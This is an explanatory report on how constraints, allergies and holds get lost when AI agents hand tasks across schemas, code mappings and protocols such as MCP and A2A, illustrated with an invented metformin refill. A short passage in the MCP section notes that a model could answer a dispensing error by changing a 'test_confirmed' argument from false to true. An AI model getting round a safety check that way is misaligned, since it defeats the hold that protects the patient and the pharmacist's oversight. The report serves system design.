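# Meaning loss when AI agents exchange tasks across different tools and schemas

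## How agents pass work to each other, and what can be lost

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and acting on the results. Developers often divide larger jobs among several agents, each working from what the previous one passed on, such as a summary, a structured message or a set of values for a software tool. Meaning loss occurs when this material arrives in the right format and the receiver can act on it, but a limit, condition or warning that governed the job on the sender's side has disappeared, changed or become optional advice.

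Take an invented case. A 71-year-old woman with diabetes and weak kidneys needs a repeat supply of metformin, a common diabetes drug, and a hospital agent asks a pharmacy agent to arrange it. The hospital's record contains four entries that matter:

- The medicine is metformin in 500 mg modified-release tablets, which release the drug slowly.
- She may take at most 1,000 mg a day. Her kidney specialist set this limit, below the usual maximum, on account of her kidneys.
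- She is allergic to tartrazine, a yellow dye that some manufacturers use in tablets.
- The pharmacy must dispense nothing until a pharmacist has confirmed a new kidney test.

The dose limit, the allergy and the kidney-test rule are constraints, which limit what the receiver may do. The kidney-test rule is also a blocker, because it forbids an action until a stated condition is met.

### Agents, tool calls and handoffs

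The word "agent" is older than language models. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent communication protocols, defines an agent broadly as a computational entity that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts. This definition also covers robots and the rule-based programs of the 1990s. Current agents differ in that a language model makes their decisions and they mostly read and write text.

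To affect anything outside the text in front of it, a model makes a tool call. It writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out. For example, a pharmacy agent checking whether metformin is in stock writes the name of a stock-checking tool and a product code. A program runs the query and adds the answer to the text in front of the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data in this way. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets agents find each other and delegate tasks.

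Often one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work, assigns parts of it to sub-agents and combines their results. A hospital orchestrator preparing a discharge might have one sub-agent read the laboratory results while another drafts the letter to the family doctor. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a developer kit in which a sub-agent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation or tool results. The orchestrator sends it task-specific content in a single prompt, receives only its final message, and may summarize that message further in its own response. If one sub-agent finds something relevant to another's work, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the information on. Anthropic builds these systems, and its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns developers that several such relays often lose critical details or summarize them away, but it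 gives no measurements to support the warning.

A handoff happens when one agent or component passes a task, with some record of it, to another. The handoff record is the text or structured data that the receiver gets instead of the sender's full context. OpenAI's *Handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, for a transfer of control. For example, the first agent calls a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`, and the refund agent takes over the conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a manager-style workflow, in which the main agent calls specialists as helpers but stays responsible for the final answer.

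In OpenAI's agent kit, the new agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer adds a filter, so not every handoff is a summary. Developers have reasons to add a filter, but a ready-made one in the kit strips all tool calls from the history, which could easily remove a laboratory result. Long conversations also undergo context compaction, which replaces older working text with a short summary to save space.

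### Schemas, vocabularies and mappings

A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values of a message or dataset. For example, the schema for a stock query might require a product code and a whole number of tablets. A validator, a program that checks messages against the schema, would then reject a query for "two boxes". Schemas exist because the same facts can be structured in many ways. *What is a schema?*, the introduction to the widely used schema language JSON Schema, shows two legitimate records of the same person and explains that an application designed for one will reject the other.

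An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them. If a drug ontology classifies metformin as a biguanide, software can infer that a rule about biguanides applies to metformin. An alignment is the full set of correspondences between two ontologies.

Health records rely heavily on code systems, which are lists of coded concepts, such as ICD for diagnoses or LOINC for laboratory tests. For instance, LOINC has codes for the estimated filtration rate of the kidneys, so that two laboratories can report the result under the same identifier. *Code Systems*, part of a guide from HL7, which publishes data-exchange standards for health care, requires each code to have exactly one meaning within its system. Older versions of ICD-9-CM, an American edition of ICD, did not meet this requirement because codes were retired and later reused with different meanings. A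 code from that system is therefore ambiguous unless its version is sent with it.

A mapping is a rule that turns entries of one schema, ontology or code system into entries of another. One line of a mapping might take the hospital's local code for a 500 mg metformin tablet to the pharmacy's code for the same product. HL7's *Terminology Maps* quotes an international definition under which a mapping between code systems follows "a documented rationale, for a given purpose". The purpose affects which target code is right, as in the example in HL7's *Resource ConceptMap* of translating from a detailed clinical vocabulary to ICD-10. A high-level category is often the right target for statistics, but billing may need the most specific codes, and choosing among them can require information that the original code does not contain. Mappings also run one way, and the reverse of a valid mapping may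 not be valid.

### The prescription's route

When the hospital agent starts on the metformin request, its working text contains the woman's notes, her test results and a letter from the specialist. It writes a short summary for the next component: repeat metformin 500 mg modified-release, maximum 1,000 mg daily, recent kidney test recommended. The summary omits the tartrazine allergy because a yellow dye doesn't look relevant to a metformin refill. It also reduces the pharmacist's confirmation to a recommendation and gives the dose limit without the specialist's name.

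A second component turns the summary into a structured message. Suppose it uses MedicationRequest, the prescription format in FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records. HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* requires four top-level fields: the status, the intent (a proposal, a plan, an order), the medication and the patient. The dosage instructions, the requester, the source of the information and the field for a maximum dose per unit of time are all optional. The component enters the 1,000 mg limit in the maximum dose field and leaves the requester and the source blank. It puts the kidney test in `note`, a free-text field for information that the other fields cannot convey.

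The format can record a hold explicitly, because the status field accepts "on-hold" and a neighboring field accepts a reason. But a component that has read only "recommended" has no reason to hold the order, so it sets the status to "active". In other cases, the format itself is too limited. For example, HL7's *dosage examples* include instructions with details that the dosage structure cannot represent.

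The pharmacy uses its own stock codes. A mapping table converts the hospital's code for the modified-release tablet to the nearest pharmacy entry, "metformin 500 mg tablet", which also covers ordinary tablets.

Then the pharmacy agent calls its dispensing tool, which accepts a patient, a product code and a quantity. The agent has read the note and records in its log that a kidney test would be advisable, but the tool has no argument for a condition on dispensing, and the agent treats the note as advice. The tool selects ordinary tablets from a manufacturer that colors them with tartrazine, and returns a success message. Restrictions on substitution belong in another optional field of the prescription, which the hospital's component left empty. HL7's default in that case is: "If nothing is specified substitution may be done."

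### Four kinds of loss

The missing allergy is an *omission*. Omissions are hard for the receiver to detect, because an empty field looks the same whether the patient has no allergies or somebody left them out. The only way to tell is to compare the field with the hospital's record.

The tablet code is a *distortion*, meaning the entry is still there but its content has changed. The pharmacy's code is broader than the hospital's and includes products that the doctor did not choose. A mapping can also lead to a narrower concept, so that the new record contains a detail nobody established, or to the wrong concept altogether. Careful mappings include a label for how the two codes relate, and HL7 accepts that perfect semantic alignment is often out of reach. Some distortion is therefore a deliberate compromise, and whether it does harm depends on how the record is used. The broader code would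 not affect a public-health researcher's count of metformin prescriptions.

The kidney test is an example of *loss of force*, because the message still mentions it but it no longer governs what the receiver does. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates "semantic availability", whether the information is still there, from "operational preservation", whether it still directs action. The paper breaks a blocker into four parts. In the prescription, these would be the stop (dispense nothing), the prerequisite (a confirmed kidney test), the authority who can lift the stop (a pharmacist) and a permitted fallback (the hospital might specify holding the order and requesting the test). "Recent kidney test recommended" keeps only a trace of the prerequisite, yet a check that searches the message for "kidney test" would still pass it.

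In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a wider term, "constraint drift", which also covers omission and distortion. In their account, a constraint has force only if it is available at the moment of action, tied to the authority under which the agent acts, checkable against what the action would do, and possible to reconstruct afterwards.

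The 1,000 mg limit on metformin reached the pharmacy with the right number but with a *loss of origin*, meaning that nobody reading the message can tell who set the limit or whether anyone confirmed it. It could be a specialist's decision about this patient, a default in the hospital's software or an agent's guess. A later agent that looks up the usual maximum for metformin will find a higher figure and, without knowing where the limit came from, may reasonably take it for a mistake.

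A name in a field is not enough to preserve where information came from. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a handoff record for engineering work that lists who produced it, the evidence, the decisions and the unresolved items, all as references to stored facts that a message cannot change. The receiver looks up the current versions and repeats the checks. It may reuse an earlier decision only if the objects, conditions, scope and versions still match. Under such a scheme, the specialist's limit would come with a pointer to the specialist's entry, and the unconfirmed kidney test would be listed as unresolved.

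### Arrival, format and meaning

Nothing in the prescription's route would have triggered an error. Three levels of agreement between sender and receiver help explain why: the message arrives, it fits the schema, and both sides give it the same meaning. Yuan and colleagues call the corresponding layers communication, syntactic and semantic. HL7's *Terminology Fundamentals* (2026) makes a similar distinction between exchanging information reliably and interpreting it correctly and consistently.

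Software can test arrival and format automatically, and the prescription passes both tests. Agreement on meaning is harder to test because a schema constrains the form of an entry. A validator confirms that the note contains text and that the product code has a permitted value, even if the text or the product is wrong. It accepts a missing allergy because the schema allows the field to be absent. According to the JSON Schema documentation, a schema cannot express certain relationships between data elements, so complex formats will probably need a second, semantic phase of validation written in a general-purpose programming language. That phase also checks only the rules that somebody thought to write down.

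Two parties can also read the same permitted value in opposite ways, as happened with the mapping code "broader". HL7 uses it to mean that the source concept is broader than the target. In working-group notes on the *ConceptMap* page of SNOMED International, the organization behind a large clinical vocabulary, it means that the target is broader. If the table entry for the metformin tablet were labeled only "broader", one reader would conclude that the pharmacy's code covers more products than the hospital's, and the other that it covers fewer. After a change request at HL7 about this risk, the responsible group voted to make a change. The codes in HL7's *ConceptMapRelationship* (2023) now include the direction, as in `source-is-broader-than-target`.

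People usually repair such misunderstandings by asking. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a flight to Springfield and a travel agent who asks whether that means Illinois or Massachusetts. A language model can ask too, if it notices the ambiguity and has somebody to ask. Asking would help with a vague product code but much less with the allergy, because nothing in the message the pharmacy agent received would prompt a question.

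### The kinds of evidence

No single method covers all of this. Mathematical work on schema translation can establish what a mapping is able to preserve, whatever carries it out, but not how often real systems fall short. Protocol specifications show which fields and checks exist and what the designers left to developers, but not whether developers implemented it. Comparing a tool definition before and after conversion to another format shows exactly which restrictions the converter dropped, though the effect on an agent's behavior needs a separate test.

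Controlled experiments come closest to the prescription case. An experimenter can keep the original constraint fixed, vary only the handoff, and watch what the receiving agent does. This makes cause and effect fairly clear, but the tasks are usually artificial. Longer chains and records of failed runs can show whether losses build up and where they occur in more realistic work, but the causes of those losses are much less clear.

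Two older fields provide evidence about distortion in particular. Ontology matching evaluations score automatically produced alignments against reference answers, and studies of clinical code mapping examine whether real medical concepts keep their meaning when translated between coding systems. Neither necessarily involves an agent acting on the result, so that a wrong code would lead to a wrong action is still an inference. Incident reports describe actual consequences, but they are a selected sample and seldom show how many similar handoffs went well. Trials of remedies test whether a particular change, such as a fuller handoff record or an extra check before action, reduces the loss under the trial's conditions.

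## Theory: what can survive translation between schemas

Suppose the hospital has four codes for a 500 mg metformin tablet: ordinary or modified-release, each with or without tartrazine. The pharmacy has a single code, and the mapping table converts all four to it. If doctors prescribe the four products equally often, no person or software that sees only the pharmacy's code can guess the original correctly more than one time in four, on average.

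### Entropy and the data processing inequality

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options, so four equally likely codes carry two bits. For options with any probabilities p(x), the measure is entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about X that remains for somebody who knows Y:

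H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y)

Let X be the hospital's code and Y the pharmacy's. Then H(X|Y) is two bits, so the mapping has lost the entire distinction among the four products. If the pharmacy had separate codes for ordinary and modified-release tablets, the mapping would lose only the one bit that records the dye.

Real codes are seldom equally common. If one product accounts for 85% of prescriptions and the other three for 5% each, the loss drops to about 0.85 bits, and a pharmacy that always assumes the most common product is right 85% of the time. But it is wrong for every patient who needed one of the other three, so a small average loss can fall entirely on a few people.

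The data processing inequality limits what later steps can do about such a loss. Suppose a component produces Z from Y and has no other access to X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the mutual information, the amount that Y reveals about X. If the hospital agent's summary contains no trace of the tartrazine allergy, no later agent that works only from the summary can put it back. A more capable model may make better use of the clues in the summary, but it cannot add to them.

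However, agents often have information beyond the message. If the receiver already has some knowledge K, its uncertainty is H(X|Y, K), which can be zero. The pharmacy may have the woman's allergy on file from an earlier visit, or its agent may have access to the hospital's record. Neither case violates the inequality, because the information arrives by another route. A language model also has general knowledge from its training, for example that doctors often lower the metformin limit for patients with weak kidneys. That helps it infer what is typical, but helps much less with a limit that a specialist set for a particular patient.

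The inequality covers only part of what the first section called loss of force. It applies when a summarizer writes "recommended" for both binding rules and mild suggestions, because that mapping is many-to-one, like the one for the tablets. But a receiver can also ignore a rule it received in full. No information is lost in that case, so information theory doesn't explain the failure.

### Chaining two mappings

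Database researchers have studied what happens when whole tables move from one structure to another. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues, in *Composing Schema Mappings*, define a schema mapping as a source schema, a target schema and a set of logical rules that relate them. A typical rule has the form

∀x (φ(x) → ∃y ψ(x, y))

This means that whenever certain rows exist in the source, certain rows must exist in the target. The "∃y" part lets a rule leave values open. For example, a rule may require every student to have an ID without specifying which one. A mapping therefore usually permits many target tables for the same source.

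Their running example applies two mappings in sequence. The first copies a table of students and courses and gives each student an ID. The second replaces the names with the IDs.

| Stage | Table | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Takes | (Alice, Math), (Alice, Art) |
| Middle | Takes1 | (Alice, Math), (Alice, Art) |
| Middle | Student | (Alice, 1234) |
| Target | Enrollment | (1234, Math), (1234, Art) |

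Suppose a developer skips the middle stage and writes one mapping from Takes to Enrollment. The obvious rule is too weak. It requires that for every student and course in Takes, some ID appears with that course in Enrollment. The correct table satisfies this rule, but so does a table with the rows (1234, Math) and (5678, Art), which splits Alice's courses between two IDs as if she were two people. The original pair of mappings excludes that table because any ID that belongs to Alice has to appear with all her courses.

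The developer could add a rule for pairs of courses: if a student takes two, some single ID appears with both. That repairs Alice's case but not that of a student with three courses. Fagin and colleagues prove that no finite list of such rules is enough, because a student with sufficiently many courses always defeats it. The developer needs a way to write that the ID depends on the student alone:

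∃f ∀n ∀c (Takes(n, c) → Enrollment(f(n), c))

Here f is a function from names to IDs. A formula that asserts that a function exists belongs to second-order logic, a richer language than either of the original mappings needed. The paper shows that rules of this kind can express any chain of such mappings, though if the first mapping leaves no values open, the simpler language is enough. Real schemas also have constraints, such as one record number per patient. *Composition with Target Constraints*, by Arenas, Fagin and Nash, shows that when the target schema has constraints like this, even second-order rules cannot always express the combined mapping.

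Alice's courses survive the two-step translation; the damage comes from translating directly. Developers of agent systems have many occasions to take this shortcut, for instance by merging a hospital-to-national table and a national-to-pharmacy table into a single direct table. Each row of the result may look right even though the link between rows is lost.

Another example in *Composing Schema Mappings* shows how a rule can disappear. The second mapping marks employees over 65 as eligible to retire, but the first never fills in the table of people over 65, so the combined mapping contains no retirement rule. Similarly, a sound rule in the pharmacy's software against giving tartrazine to allergic patients would never apply if no earlier component filled in the allergy field.

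### Translating back

An exact inverse would undo a schema mapping, so translating data out and back would return the original. *Inverting Schema Mappings* (Fagin, 2006) calls the exact definition "somewhat elusive", because a mapping can permit many targets for one source and many sources for one target. Under Fagin's definition, a mapping followed by its inverse must equal the identity mapping, and few mappings have such an inverse. Mappings that drop a column don't have one, and neither do mappings that merge two tables without recording which table each row came from.

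In *Quasi-inverses of schema mappings*, Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2007) relax the requirement by ignoring differences between sources that are equivalent for the exchange. They prove that a quasi-inverse exists whenever each rule starts from a single source row, but some other simple mappings have none. One such mapping turns a table of direct flights into a list of city pairs that a passenger can travel between with one change and a separate list of cities where passengers change, without recording which change belongs to which trip.

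A quasi-inverse suits somebody who wants to send the data through the same mapping again. For the metformin tablets, it could return the wrong product, because all four products give the same pharmacy code and therefore count as equivalent.

Arenas, Pérez and Riveros, in *The Recovery of a Schema Mapping*, ask instead what one can safely conclude about the source. In their example, a company's database records where employees live and work, and who drives to work. A mapping produces a shuttle-bus list of everyone who lives and works in different places and does not drive. From a name on the list, one can conclude that the person lives and works in different places, but not which places they are.

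A reverse mapping is a recovery if the possibilities it allows always include the original data. A *maximum recovery* narrows those possibilities as far as any recovery can. In the example, it specifies that the employee lives and works in different places and does not drive to work. Every mapping built from the kind of rule described above has a maximum recovery, even though many of these mappings have no inverse. However, Arenas and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a proposed reverse mapping is a recovery.

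For the pharmacy's tablet code, a maximum recovery would be "one of these four products". An agent that writes "ordinary tablet" because that is what most patients get is guessing, and the next agent cannot tell the guess from a fact.

As with the tablet code, the harm from a loss depends on how the receiver uses the record. In *Query Language based Inverses of Schema Mappings*, Arenas, Pérez and colleagues account for this by recovering only what a chosen class of queries could have retrieved from the source. Their classes are formal, such as queries that join tables and select matching rows, but the idea also applies to tasks.

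### Five steps at 95%

People often argue that losses compound along a chain of agents. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of preserving a constraint, the constraint has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of surviving all five. The chance that all three of the prescription's constraints survive is only 46%. This calculation assumes that losses are independent and that nobody repairs them.

Losses at different steps are probably not independent when the same model runs every step. Suppose each of five steps would drop the same 5% of the original constraints, for example because the model always omits dye allergies. All the loss then happens at the first step, and 95% of constraints survive the chain. If each step instead drops a different 5%, with no overlap, 75% survive. As long as each step would drop 5% of the original constraints and nothing is restored, survival must be between 75% and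 95%. The usual estimate of 77%, which assumes independence, is near the pessimistic end of that range.

An estimate based on a constant 5% loss rate can still be far too optimistic, because the rate may not hold along the chain. A developer who measures it on complete, clearly written records learns little about what happens to a constraint that an earlier agent has softened. If the loss rate rises from 5% to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% over five steps, only 44% of constraints survive. Correlated errors also weaken double-checking. Two independent reviewers who each miss 5% of problems would both miss a given problem only 0.25% of the time, whereas two copies of a model with identical blind spots would do so 5% of the time.

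Repair can change the figure even more. Suppose that after every step, a check against the hospital's record finds and restores 80% of newly lost constraints. The loss per step falls to 1%, and about 95% of constraints survive five steps. A single check just before dispensing, with the same catch rate, does equally well if nobody has acted on the damaged record before then. Both checks need the hospital's record, because an agent that rereads only the latest message may notice a gap but has to guess what is missing.

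The percentages also treat all content as equally important. A handoff record that loses one of its 20 statements has 95% fidelity by count. If the missing statement is the pharmacy's opening hours, the loss hardly matters, but if it is the kidney-test rule, the handoff has failed. A chain that scores 77% could keep every constraint, while one that scores 99% could lose the same allergy each time. The compounding formula can show how small losses might add up, but it's a poor substitute for measuring a real chain.

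### Round-trip checks

A sender that cannot inspect every mapping in a network can send a query round it and see what comes back. Aberer, Cudré-Mauroux and Hauswirth, in *Semantic Gossiping*, designed this method for networks of databases whose users write mappings to one another's schemas, some of them wrong. Each database, or peer, translates a query into a neighbor's schema and forwards it, and the neighbor does the same. Some routes eventually lead back to the sender, which compares the returned query with the original, field by field:

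- If a field comes back as itself, the sender's confidence in the mappings on that route rises.
- If it comes back as a different field, confidence falls.
- If it has vanished, some schema on the route had no place for it. This leaves confidence in the mappings unchanged, and a separate score tracks lost fields.

In the paper's example, eight peers share photographs, and one of them searches by "Creator". Its link to one neighbor translates the field as "Author", and its link to another translates it as "Manufacturer". The query returns intact along a route through the "Author" link, but returns with the wrong field along two routes through the "Manufacturer" link. The "Author" link scores 0.58 and the "Manufacturer" link scores 0.34, and the peer stops using the "Manufacturer" link for this query.

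For *The Chatty Web*, the same researchers, Aberer, Cudré-Mauroux and Hauswirth, tried the method on translations written by seven people in their laboratory, who had also designed the formats for describing projects. One translation turned "title" into "acronym". Three round trips exposed the error, and the link's score fell to 0.26, below the cutoff of 0.5. A correct link scored 0.79. The researchers then fixed this error and introduced a new error one link further from the sender. The score of the sender's own link on that route fell only to 0.69, so the sender kept using it.

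A round trip tests only the loop as a whole, and two errors can cancel. Suppose the mapping to the pharmacy turns "maximum daily dose" into "usual daily dose", and the mapping back does the reverse. The field returns unchanged, although the pharmacy has read a limit as a routine dose. Aberer and colleagues call these compensating errors and allow for them with a probability δ. If the sender's own link is correct, and each of the m other links is independently wrong with probability ε, the chance of a positive result is

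(1 − ε)ᵐ + [1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ] δ

If the sender's own link is wrong, a positive result requires a compensating error elsewhere, and only the second term remains. If there are five other links, each 95% reliable, and δ is 0.1, a correct link passes 80% of the time and a wrong one about 2%, so passing is good evidence that the link is correct. If δ is 0.5, the figures are 89% and 11%, so passing is weaker evidence. Compensation could be quite likely if one language model writes the translations in both directions, because it may apply the same misreading each time.

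A round-trip check can also miss many-to-one mappings. If the pharmacy's code always converts back to the ordinary tablet without tartrazine, a round trip with that product succeeds, and only tests with the other three reveal the problem. The check can miss loss of force completely, because an agent might return "dispense nothing until a pharmacist has confirmed the test" word for word and then dispense without that confirmation.

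Aberer and colleagues also check the returned data, which can catch some errors that cancel out in the query. If a product code determines the tablet's strength in the sender's own table, returned rows with the same code should show the same strength. The check works only where the two databases have entries in common.

In simulations with 25 peers and 10% of mappings wrong at the start, peers used this kind of feedback to correct their own mappings. With five links per peer, round trips alone let them correct most or all of the errors within nine rounds. With few links, the peers had too little feedback, and the results could get worse. An ordinary chain of agent handoffs is closer to the sparse case, since it often has a single route and no mapping back to the start. Even in a dense network, the peers reach only a consensus, which could be wrong.

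### The argument against natural language

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, trace the problem to text itself. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, which the paper treats as its internal state h. To communicate, it converts the state to a message, f(h). Several states can produce the same message, so the receiver can reconstruct only an approximation, ĥ. The paper averages the squared error over the agents and adds it up over all steps:

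L = Σ E‖h − ĥ‖²

It describes this sum as an upper bound on the total error and argues that the sum cannot reach zero. On this account, errors accumulate until the agents' behavior diverges.

The many-to-one assumption is reasonable for short messages, but a long enough text could encode a state exactly. A list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each contains at most 65,536 bits, which about 4,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 could encode. Agents don't write such messages, and a model's full working state is much larger, so some loss is normal in practice. Under the assumption, the error cannot reach zero, because if two different states both occur and produce the same message, no receiver can reconstruct both from the message alone.

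The upper bound does not follow. The formula adds up the errors that arise at each step, but the final error also depends on what each agent does with the error it inherits. Suppose every step adds an error of size 1 in the same direction, and each agent multiplies the inherited error by a factor K. After five steps:

| K | Final error | Final error squared | Sum in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
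| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 31 | 961 | 5 |

The sum is too low in two of the three cases, including the one where agents pass errors on without enlarging them. A valid upper bound would need assumptions about K and about whether errors point in the same direction, and the paper makes neither.

The inference from inaccurate states to wrong behavior is also weak. Two hospital agents could have very different internal states and both hold the order until a pharmacist confirms the test, so a message that doesn't distinguish them loses nothing the pharmacy needs. But a very small error could change an order from "on-hold" to "active". The squared distance between states doesn't measure whether an error changes behavior. The model also leaves out receivers that can consult the original record.

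Zhou and colleagues would prefer models trained from the start to exchange structured numerical messages. These messages might preserve more of the sender's state, but the data processing inequality applies to them too, and a compressed one can still omit an allergy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people can read and debug text much more easily. A pharmacist can find the kidney test in the note on the metformin order, whereas a list of numbers would need a reliable translation back into words.

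## What the agent protocols carry and what they leave out

A protocol's specification shows which parts of a handoff have a defined place in the message and which of them the receiver has to act on. Capitalized keywords indicate how strict each rule is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reason, and MAY leaves the choice to the developer. These keywords bind the people who write the software, so a rule affects the behavior of a language model on the receiving side only if the software enforces it or the model reads it as text and follows it.

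### KQML and FIPA ACL

Two agent languages from the 1990s put more meaning into the message format than current protocols do. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and FIPA ACL (the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents' Agent Communication Language) labeled each message with a speech act, such as telling, asking or requesting. A message could also name the ontology that defined its terms. In the metformin case, the label would have marked the message as a request rather than a report, and the ontology would have fixed the meaning of "metformin". But the label applied to the message as a whole, so the sender would still have had to state the kidney-test rule explicitly in the message.

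Yuan and colleagues attribute the limited use of these languages largely to their dependence on ontologies that experts had to build by hand. The languages were hard to scale or connect to web services, and often too brittle for open-ended settings. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) later used message types such as propose, accept, reject and counter, which *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) traces to FIPA ACL. ACP merged into A2A in August 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026), but A2A messages have no field for a speech act.

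### An MCP tool definition

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an AI application that connects to it. The client fetches a list of tool definitions, the model chooses a tool, and the client sends the call to the server. The pharmacy's dispensing tool from the metformin case might have this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "dispense_medicine",
  "description": "Dispenses a medicine. Use only after a pharmacist has confirmed any required test.",
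  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "patient_id": { "type": "string" },
      "product_code": { "type": "string" },
      "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["patient_id", "product_code", "quantity"]
  }
}
```

The official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also allows an output schema and behavior hints. The fields differ greatly in force:

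| Field | Contents | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Identifier of the tool | Yes. A call to an unknown tool returns an error. |
| `description` | Free text about what the tool does | No. It only informs the model. |
| `inputSchema` | Permitted arguments, in JSON Schema | Yes. The server MUST validate all inputs. |
| `outputSchema` (optional) | Structure of the result | Partly. The server MUST follow it, and the client SHOULD check. |
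| `annotations` (optional) | Hints about the tool's behavior | No. The client MUST distrust them unless it trusts the server. |

The rule about the pharmacist is in the description, so the server does not check calls against it. A model may well follow the rule, but the protocol treats calls that break it no differently.

The input schema is binding only for arguments that the tool's developer thought to define. JSON Schema accepts extra arguments by default. If the pharmacy agent added `"hold_until": "kidney test confirmed"` to its call, the call would pass validation and the tool would probably ignore the addition, but the agent's log would show that it had sent the condition. Setting `additionalProperties` to false would make the same call fail, and the agent would at least learn that the tool cannot accept a condition. The specification recommends this setting only for tools without parameters.

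The behavior hints describe the tool in general, for example whether it only reads data or may also destroy it, so they aren't suited to holding one patient's dose limit. An output schema could be more useful. If it required the pharmacy's result to list the exact product and its ingredients, the hospital agent could notice the tartrazine, though only after the pharmacy had dispensed the tablets.

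MCP also relies on people to check tool calls. A human SHOULD always be able to deny a call, and clients SHOULD show the user its inputs before making it. In the metformin case, that person would see a normal-looking patient number, product code and quantity, but nothing about a kidney test.

The most reliable place for the blocker is the server's own code. The dispensing tool could look up the patient's test and return an error if no pharmacist has confirmed it, whatever the agent has read. A true-or-false argument called `test_confirmed` would be less reliable. Under the specification, such errors are meant to help models "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters", so a model could respond by changing false to true.

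### MCP's revision of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project released a revision that its preview had described as the largest since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By then, developers were downloading the main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The main change is that the core protocol is now stateless. Clients and servers used to open a session with a handshake, and the server could store information about the session. Now each request carries its own protocol version and client details. A server that needs to link one call to the next returns a handle, such as an order number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument.

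This could protect a constraint. The pharmacy's server could store the order with its dose limit and its hold, and the agents would only need to pass on the order number, so no summary could weaken the hold. But the model has to carry the number forward. If context compaction drops it and the agent opens a new order, the hold stays attached to the old one. The announcement reports that visible handles work better than hidden session state, but it gives no measurements.

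A second change concerns schemas. The Model Context Protocol changelog lists full support for the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema in tool definitions, which includes conditional rules. The pharmacy could require a `kidney_test_id` whenever the product code is one of its metformin codes:

```json
"if":   { "properties": { "product_code": { "enum": ["MET500", "MET850"] } } },
"then": { "required": ["kidney_test_id"] }
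```

This rule moves part of the blocker from the description to a field that the server has to check. The schema can only establish that an ID is present, and a model could generate one that doesn't exist, so the server still has to look it up. Some model providers also accept only part of JSON Schema, so a conditional rule may not reach the model.

The revision also changes how a server requests input during a call. The server returns a result of type `input_required` with its questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says in the announcement that the company's tools will be able to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. The pharmacy's server could request the pharmacist's confirmation in the same way. But the request goes to whoever is using the client, and the server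 would have to determine separately whether that person is a hospital clerk.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients and servers can now declare optional extensions in a standard field. A pharmacy extension, for example, could define a dose limit and a hold. But MCP software kits don't have to support any extensions to conform to the protocol, according to the project's guidance on extensions.

### A2A and opaque agents

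A2A connects an agent to another agent, perhaps one from another company. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation says that more than 150 organizations support the protocol and that it is used in production in areas including supply chains and financial services.

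Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the pharmacy publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its agent, how to reach it, and its skills, such as refilling prescriptions. The hospital agent sends a message made of parts, each containing text, a file, a link or structured data. The pharmacy agent may answer directly or open a task, which has an ID and passes through states such as "working" and "completed". The task's output, such as a dispensing record, comes back as an artifact.

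Under A2A's guiding principle, opaque execution, agents cooperate using what they declare and exchange, without sharing their plans, memory or tools. This lets competing companies connect their agents without revealing how the agents work. It also means the hospital agent cannot see that the pharmacy's dispensing tool has no argument for a condition. The hospital agent receives the status "completed", and learns which tablet the patient got only if the pharmacy includes this in the artifact.

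An A2A skill has no input or output schema. The specification requires an ID, a name, a description and some tags, and lets the agent list the media types it accepts. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the same data model, shows the same fields. A media type such as `application/json` shows that the pharmacy can receive structured data, but not whether it expects a field for allergies or what that field is called. An MCP tool definition is much more precise about this.

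In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for its open IT tickets in a particular structure by putting a schema in the message's metadata, a free-form area for additional information. The agent's answer follows the schema, but the core protocol doesn't require an agent to read a schema placed there.

Several other rules affect whether a condition reaches the agent that needs it:

- Software SHOULD ignore fields it doesn't recognize. This allows older and newer versions to work together, but a field called `doNotDispenseBefore` would disappear without an error.
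- Agents decide which messages to keep in a task's history, and may not store those from before the task began.
- A client that retrieves a task can ask for only the most recent messages, and the server may return fewer still. With a limit of three, the original request drops out after three later messages, along with any condition that appears only there.

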